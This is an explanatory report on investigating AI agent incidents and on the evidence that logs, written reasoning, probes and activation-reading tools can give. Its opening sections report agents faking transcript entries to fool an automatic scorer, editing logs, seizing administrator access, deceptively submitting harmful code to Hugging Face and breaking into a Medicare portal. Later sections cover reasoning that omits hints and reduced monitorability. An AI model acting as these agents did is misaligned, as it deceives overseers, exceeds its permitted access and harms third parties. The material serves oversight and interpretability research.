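Agents had faked some entries. At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, contained an action that had not happened as recorded. In one, the agent appeared to run a command that prints "REAL", but the recorded output was "SPOOFTEST" because a different command had run in its place. The agents were working on ways to fool the automatic scorer. All the fakes the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but the investigators could not rule out subtler ones.

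Agents also edited or deleted logs they could reach from inside their own environments. This did not affect the transcripts, because OpenAI recorded them by a separate mechanism, which is a strong argument for keeping logs where agents cannot write to them. The message board was less secure, because agents had gained administrator access to the system that held it before OpenAI copied the board on 20 July. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that anyone had altered the board much, but they cannot be certain.

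### Too much to read

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long. If they averaged two million, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 65 years of full-time work to read all 1,300. The messages were shorter but hard to follow out of context. In the first message on the main board, zzHELP_PHASEONE_ARV010841_NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA, an agent asked for help with a task it had concluded was impossible.

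The investigators therefore had GPT-5.6 Sol agents do most of the reading, using about $400,000 in computing credits that OpenAI provided free. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, too much to check thoroughly. One agent missed a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

A summary can also mislead without stating anything false. One agent in the attack had submitted harmful code to Hugging Face under a description that made it look like a routine test. The model's summary of the transcript did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked for a second review, another copy of the model wrote that the first might have overstated the problem, because the other agents on the board had approved the action. Wijk and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol often uncritically adopted the point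 of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading.

The investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol for analysis, and about 5% of the agents in the attack were running the same model. They noticed no deliberate lies in its analysis but are not confident they would have detected them. The failures they did catch are a good reason to have people read a random sample of the original records, as well as the passages a model selects.

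### The Medicare portal

Even a complete log is useful only once someone looks at it. In June 2026, OpenAI had an agent research public spending on medicine in an internal test. The agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and read files that were not public. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses emails and text messages that the government released in November to reconstruct what happened next.

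| Australian Eastern Standard Time | Event | Time since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June, 4–5 a.m. | The agent breaks into the portal | – |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the breach | 54 days |
| 10 September, 2.42 a.m. | OpenAI emails the agency that runs the portal | 83 days |
| 11 September, 2.12 p.m. | The agency's staff see the email | 84 days |

OpenAI found the breach while reviewing what it described as billions of test and training runs. It had the evidence in its records for nearly eight weeks before anyone there noticed. The Australian government had not noticed either, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's investigation will examine why its systems failed to detect the breach. After finding the breach, OpenAI took another four weeks to notify the agency, a delay it attributed to "validating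 and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* gives a delay of 84 days before the email, one more than the table. It counts from 18 June to 10 September, which seems to mix two time zones. In UTC, the breach happened on 18 June and the email went out on 9 September, 83 days later. The delay is also 83 days in the other time zone. The one-day difference matters little here, but mixing time zones could put two events in the wrong order.

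OpenAI told the agency that it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records. The strength of that reassurance depends on how complete OpenAI's logs are. If a log captures 93% of an agent's actions and its readers recognise what they see, finding no sign of a particular action is strong evidence, but not proof, that the agent didn't take it. The action becomes about fourteen times less likely, because only 7% of such actions would go unrecorded.

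Before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI also missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) reports that OpenAI learned its own agents were behind the attack only when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and heard that this had already been done. Each company had part of the evidence, and they had to compare what they had to find out who was responsible.

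### Flight recorders

Some people want AI incidents investigated as thoroughly as air accidents. A reader commenting on the forum version of the METR report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, criticised OpenAI's restrictions and called for "NTSB-level access", referring to the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes.

An access log is like an airliner's flight data recorder, which stores measurements such as speed, height and the positions of the controls. An agent's written reasoning is a little like the cockpit voice recorder, which stores the crew's speech and other sounds. If a pilot pulls the nose up at the wrong moment, the data recorder shows when and how far. The voice recorder may reveal why, though pilots do not say everything they think.

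Flight recorders can have gaps too. In January 2024 a panel blew out of the side of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 in flight. The aircraft landed safely, but its voice recorder kept only the latest two hours of sound. Nobody switched it off in time, so it recorded over the accident.

Air investigators can calculate how an aircraft should have moved from the positions of its controls and compare the result with the recorded path. Nobody can calculate what an agent should have done without running the model. Agents have also faked entries in their transcripts, whereas pilots cannot fake the recorder's measurements. However, a developer can put the same agent through the same events hundreds of times, which is impossible with a crew. OpenAI had an obvious safety reason for locking its research model away, but doing so also prevented the investigators from running these repeated tests.

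### The European Union's logging duty

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act will require "high-risk" AI systems, such as those employers use to choose job applicants, to keep logs. AgenticRail's *EU AI Act August 2026* quotes the article's central requirement, that these systems must technically allow for "the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and significant changes to the system, and monitor how it works in use. MCP Blog's *EU AI Act Article 12 delay* (2026) adds that companies must keep the logs for at least six months.

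The duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law has postponed it. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), published after the change came into force, the duty will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those used in hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices.

AgenticRail goes further and argues that the logs must let someone reconstruct why the system was permitted to take an action. An access log could meet that standard if it recorded the permissions in force at the time. The quoted requirement does not include reconstructing why the model chose the action.

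Keeping logs for six months would have been long enough in the Medicare case, where OpenAI found the breach after 54 days, but if a breach took seven months to find, a company could lawfully have deleted the evidence by then. Article 12 would probably not have applied to either of OpenAI's incidents, even if it had been in force, because both involved internal tests and the Act largely exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market.

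## Written reasoning and probes as partial evidence

A log can show that an agent opened a file, but not what the network did with the contents. Researchers can learn something about that by reading the text a model writes before it answers, or by translating its activations into labels or words. Each method covers only part of the computation, and researchers need a further experiment to find out whether that part affected the answer.

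### How written reasoning takes part in the computation

Many models write out their working before they answer. Developers call this text the chain of thought. As in any text a model writes, each new token depends on those before it.

Writing lets a model do calculations that are too long for one pass through its layers. Suppose a standard transformer has 60 layers and works out in layer 50 that 4 + 17 = 21. Attention can carry that result to later positions, but only into layers 51 to 60. The result can reach the earlier layers only if the model writes it out, because the token "21" then enters the next pass at the first layer and all 60 layers can work on it.

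Researchers can test whether an answer depends on a written step by changing the step. If a model is calculating (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, they can replace its "21" with "31" and let it continue. If the answer changes from 49 to 69, the model used the altered number. If it stays at 49, the model may have corrected the mistake or worked out the result without relying on the text. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes an earlier study that truncated, paraphrased and inserted mistakes into Claude models' reasoning. The answers depended on the text much more in some tasks than in others.

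Researchers call reasoning faithful if it reports what actually produced the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to do the task. Models can also keep writing long after they have settled on an answer, which some researchers call "performative" reasoning. The paper also cites a proposal to treat the text as the stored state of a calculation rather than as a message to a reader. Someone's rough working on paper can likewise be essential to a sum without explaining why they chose that method.

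### What the text can leave out

When a model produces an answer, attention lets it use the question and the activations at every earlier position as well as the written reasoning. A hint in the question can therefore change the answer without appearing in the reasoning. The hint can also affect which argument the model writes, so that each step looks sound but the text leaves out why the model chose it.

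Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in 2025. As Young recounts, they took multiple-choice questions from MMLU (many academic subjects) and GPQA (graduate-level science) and added six kinds of hint, such as an expert's supposed opinion or an answer key in the question's metadata. When a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint was typically longer than reasoning that mentioned it.

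If the reasoning mentions only 25% of the hints that influence answers, the absence of a mention is weak evidence that a hint had no influence. Suppose a hint had a 50% chance of influencing an answer, and the reasoning never mentions hints that had no influence. If the reasoning doesn't mention the hint, the probability that the hint had an influence falls only from 50% to 0.75/1.75, or 43%. If the reasoning mentioned 90% of influential hints, the probability would fall to 9%.

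Some newer models come close to 90%. Young repeated the experiment on 12 openly available models, using 498 questions and hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and bigger models were not consistently better. But DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice its rate in Anthropic's study. Young thinks his more explicit hints, updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement probably explain the difference.

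The definition matters a great deal. Young's main results come from a language model that judged whether the reasoning presented the answer as depending on the hint. He also tried a cruder method, which accepted any reasoning that contained certain keywords and sent the rest to three other models. The table gives both results for the five hints that consisted of added text. (The sixth kind reordered the options so that the wrong answer always came first.)

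| What the hint claimed about the wrong answer | Acknowledged, main judge | Acknowledged, cruder method |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose it in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes it | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata gives it as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects it | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| It came from unauthorised access to the answer key | 79.4% | 88.4% |

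The gap for the professor makes sense because a model can mention the professor in its reasoning and still present the answer as its own independent work. Young also searched the reasoning and the final answers separately for keywords, and found them in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. Someone who sees only the answer therefore misses most of the acknowledgements.

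*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a model's written reasoning can be faithful even if it doesn't mention a hint. For example, a hint might lead the model to consider an option it would otherwise have skipped, and the argument it then writes might determine the answer. The reasoning would omit the hint but still report a real, later cause of the answer.

The hint test can also count answers that changed by chance as influenced by the hint. If a model switches to the hinted answer on 20% of questions, but would have switched to it on 2% anyway, a tenth of those switches had nothing to do with the hint. *CRoS* (2026) reduces this problem by using open-ended questions, where a random change is unlikely to match the hint. It also uses only questions the model gets right without the hint.

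*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) studies another kind of omission, in which a model departs from a source document it should keep to. GPT-4o's most common failure was to discuss the document's structure without mentioning the departure. In 65.1% of cases, a Claude Sonnet model argued in its reasoning that the source was misinformation, then gave an unfaithful answer. The paper describes this pattern as especially dangerous because it looks responsible to someone who hasn't seen the original instructions. But to someone who has seen them, the Claude model's text is more informative than GPT-4o's because it gives a reason for the departure.

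*Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) measures faithfulness without planted hints by comparing the steps whose meaning supports an answer with the steps that affect the model's prediction of it. If the last two steps justify the answer but the prediction depends mostly on an unrelated remark at the start, the answer counts as less faithful. Answers that depended more on unrelated steps tended to be more uncertain, with correlations between 0.48 and 0.88. Unfaithfulness had no consistently clear relationship with whether the answer was right, so a correct answer is poor evidence that the reasoning is faithful.

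### GPT-6 Astra's reasoning

Even faithful reasoning may omit what an investigator needs. Researchers use "monitorability" to mean how well someone can detect a model's relevant behaviour from the available evidence, which here is its written reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (3 September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's monitorability is lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's and that Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning. The accompanying system card calls the decrease "substantial", according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

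OpenAI also reports that Astra is better aligned than Sol overall, so less informative reasoning does not necessarily mean worse behaviour, though it does make the behaviour harder to check from the text. OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought.

Future model designs could make the text even less informative. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped transformers, which pass the running sum through some of the same layers more than once. Such a model can do more computation before writing each token, so it depends less on writing down intermediate results. The experts Fortune spoke to did not think this necessarily made Astra's reasoning harder to monitor, but they feared that other companies would extend the technique until people could not follow a model's reasoning steps at all.

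### Training a linear probe

A probe is a small classifier that reads one piece of information from a network's activations. To build one that detects past-tense sentences, a researcher runs the network on sentences with known tenses and saves one layer's activations for each. Suppose the layer produces only two numbers per sentence, and these are (2, 1) and (4, 1) for the past-tense sentences and (0, 3) and (2, 3) for the present-tense ones.

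The averages are (3, 1) and (1, 3). Subtracting the second from the first gives the direction (2, −2), which the probe uses as weights. For a new sentence with activations (3, 2), the score is 2 × 3 − 2 × 2 = 2. The point midway between the averages scores 0, so a positive score means "past". In practice, researchers usually let an algorithm called logistic regression choose the weights *w* and a constant *b*, and convert the score into a probability:

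*p* = 1/(1 + exp(−(*w* · *x* + *b*)))

With the weights above and *b* = 0, a score of 2 gives a probability of 88%.

Real activation lists are so long that a probe can easily fit chance patterns. With the 7,168 numbers in DeepSeek-R1's running sum, a probe can almost always separate a thousand examples perfectly, even if the labels were assigned by coin toss. Researchers therefore have to test the probe on examples it has not seen.

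*Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) describes a careful method for training and testing probes. For one set of texts, the researchers asked models to solve problems step by step. For another, they supplied the answer and asked for a convincing argument that led to it. They then removed these instructions, ran the models on the questions and the reasoning, and saved every layer's activations at the last position. They compressed each layer's activations to 50 numbers, trained probes on four fifths of the examples, and tested them on the remaining fifth, repeating this until every example had been used for testing. They also shuffled the labels 200 times to see how well a probe could do by chance, accounting for their choice of layers.

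Removing the instructions was essential, because otherwise a probe could succeed just by detecting that the prompt had supplied the answer. Even without them, the two kinds of reasoning might differ in style, and a probe could detect that difference rather than how the model reached its answer.

### Control tasks and unused information

A probe tested on new sentences can still succeed by recognising words it saw in training. A tense probe, for example, could learn that "walked" and "built" go with the past without finding any general representation of tense. To check for this, researchers use a control task, in which they give each word a fixed, arbitrary label, such as A for "bridge" and B for "walked", and train a probe to predict the labels. The network was not trained on these labels, so the probe can succeed only by recognising words.

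Suppose the tense probe is right 90% of the time. If a control probe of the same design is right 85% of the time, word recognition could account for most of the tense probe's success. If the control probe is right only 55% of the time, the tense result is more convincing. Researchers call the difference between the two accuracies selectivity, which is 5 percentage points in the first case and 35 in the second.

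Even a highly selective probe shows only that information is present. Between 2016 and 2019, researchers used probes to find many kinds of information in language models, including syntactic categories and sentence length. Barez and colleagues warn that researchers should consider what such findings establish. Suppose a network stores "this text is in Spanish" in two neurons, *p* and *q*, each 1 for Spanish and 0 otherwise, and later layers use only *q*. A probe on *p* would identify Spanish correctly every time, even though *p* has no effect on the answer.

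An experimenter can remove the direction the probe found and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Removing *q* changes it, but removing *p* doesn't. As with any ablation, though, a backup elsewhere in the network can hide the effect. Removal can also damage other information stored in an overlapping direction, so a change in behaviour doesn't prove that losing the labelled information caused it.

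### Reading the words a model is disposed to produce

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) describes the Jacobian lens, a method for reading activations that needs no labelled examples. Gurnee and colleagues used it on several of Anthropic's Claude models to look for activation patterns that would make a model more likely to produce a particular word, either immediately or later in the text.

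The lens estimates how a small change in the running sum at a middle layer, *h*, would alter the running sum at the last layer, both at the same position and at later ones. For each prompt, these rates of change form a table called a Jacobian. Gurnee and colleagues average the tables over many positions and a thousand prompts to get a single table, *J*, for each layer. The model's own final table, *W*, then turns the result into a score for every token:

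scores = *W* · norm(*Jh*)

where "norm" rescales the numbers. The average matters because a pattern may promote a word in one prompt for some accidental reason. If strengthening a pattern by one unit raises the score for "spider" by 0.6 in one prompt and 0.2 in another, the average effect is 0.4. A pattern that promotes "spider" in one prompt and suppresses it equally in another averages to zero.

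One of the prompts was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although neither the prompt nor the answer, "8", contains the word. The researchers then measured the amounts of the spider and ant patterns in the running sum and swapped the two amounts, which changed the answer to "6".

They tried the same kind of swap on 50 questions with an unstated middle step. It produced the answer that matched the new concept in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swaps of the middle step took effect about 17% earlier than swaps of the answers, which suggests that the models worked out the animal first. This is evidence against the alternative explanation that the spider pattern already contained some of the "8" pattern, so that the swap inserted the answer directly.

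The team also compared the lens with probes built from the average activations for each middle concept. They split each probe's pattern into a part the lens could express as a combination of up to 25 word patterns and a remainder. The first part accounted for only about 10–15% of the variation, but swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61% of 90 questions. Swapping the much larger remainder did so in 28%, and in only 6% when the researchers prevented the concept from returning to the first part in later layers. Most of what a probe detects can therefore have little effect on the answer.

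A word may also appear in the lens without the model using it for the task. When Sonnet 4.5 read a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the lens whether the task was to name the language, name a famous author who wrote in it, or continue the passage. When the researchers swapped the Spanish pattern for the French one, the model named French as the language and Victor Hugo as the author, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. The results were similar across eight passages. The model must have used other information about the language to continue the text.

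A model can also use information that doesn't appear in the lens. Models can break lines of text at the right width, which requires tracking the line's length. While Sonnet 4.5 did this, almost no number words appeared in the lens, but they did appear when someone asked for the length.

In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest word patterns at each position across a range of layers. At the heaviest setting, accuracy fell to nearly zero on questions with an intermediate step but barely changed on simple classification. Accuracy on school-level mathematics problems held up much better when Sonnet 4.5 wrote out its working than when it answered directly. The researchers think the text held intermediate results that the model would otherwise have had to hold internally. This is good evidence that a model can use its written reasoning to reach an answer, even though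 that reasoning can also omit a hint.

The lens has patterns only for single tokens, so a concept such as "prompt injection" appears as two separate words, if it appears at all. It also does not show how concepts relate, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" could all appear without any sign that the eight legs belong to the spider. Readings from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise, and the researchers cannot make sense of some readings from later layers.

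### Describing activations in sentences

A natural language autoencoder produces whole sentences instead of separate words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built such systems from two language models. A verbaliser turns an activation list into a description, and a reconstructor tries to recover the list from the description alone. If *h* is the original list, scaled to length 1, and *ĥ* is the reconstruction, the verbaliser's reward is

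−|*h* − *ĥ*|²

so training favours descriptions that help the reconstructor. Sparse autoencoders have a similar aim but use features instead of sentences.

This reward does not require the description to be true. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested the four systems that Anthropic had released. One language model, given only the description, answered questions about the original text, such as its topic or tense, and picked its true continuation from ten candidates. Another compared each claim in the description with the original text.

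| Model whose activations the system described | Questions about the text answered correctly | Right continuation chosen | Claims the text contradicted or did not support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4% | 98.0% | 92.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.7% | 96.6% | 83.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85.7% | 98.2% | 76.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7% | 99.0% | 76.4% |

The descriptions therefore contained a lot of both useful information and invented detail. One passage gave the real name of a performer called Jonn Hart as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description correctly indicated that the passage was about someone's real name, but gave the name as Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. An auditor could learn the subject of the passage from this description but should not trust the details.

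Some of the unsupported claims might be true of the model's activations, because a model can infer things the text does not state. Such inference is unlikely to explain three different names for one person. When Lek and colleagues trained their own versions on three models, invented content and bad writing increased as reconstruction improved.

The verbaliser can also get no reward for accurate information. Lek and colleagues consider an activation that is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. If a description correctly says that the activation is horizontal, left and right remain equally likely. Any single guess then has an average squared error of 2, the same as with no description, so including this fact doesn't increase the reward. In their alternative, the reconstructor cleans up a noisy copy of the activation, and the fact that the original is horizontal helps with this task.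 Descriptions trained this way remained about as useful, and made-up content increased less during training.

A description can also identify an activation without explaining it. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a study in which descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Yet simple linear probes were better at classifying the same activations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes how the verbaliser first learns to imitate Claude's summaries of the preceding text. An auditor who already has that text gains little from another summary of it.

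### Using these tools for the three goals

Probes are a practical way to monitor typical behaviour. They take little computation, and researchers can measure their error rates on labelled cases. Those rates should hold for new cases that resemble the labelled ones. Probes are most useful for detecting things that don't appear in the model's answer. The Jacobian lens can suggest what to look for. During safety tests, for example, it sometimes showed the words "fake" and "fictional", a sign that Claude had recognised the situation as a test.

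An investigator needs an experiment to explain one answer. Replacing "spider" with "ant" is convincing because it changes the answer from eight legs to six, and changing a number in written reasoning can be just as informative. A probe score or a verbal description is better used to suggest what to change. Written reasoning is the easiest place to start, and an explicit acknowledgement of a hint there is worth taking seriously. But the hint experiments show that written reasoning can often leave out a cause.

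None of these tools can rule out a failure by finding no sign of it. A probe detects only the property labelled in its training data, and the lens missed the length of a line that the model was tracking. Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that monitoring with the lens is sufficient, partly because a well-practised harmful behaviour might not involve the patterns it reads. Using several tools helps less if they miss the same cases. Two tools that each miss 10% of failures would together miss 1% if their errors were independent, but up to 10% if their errors overlapped.
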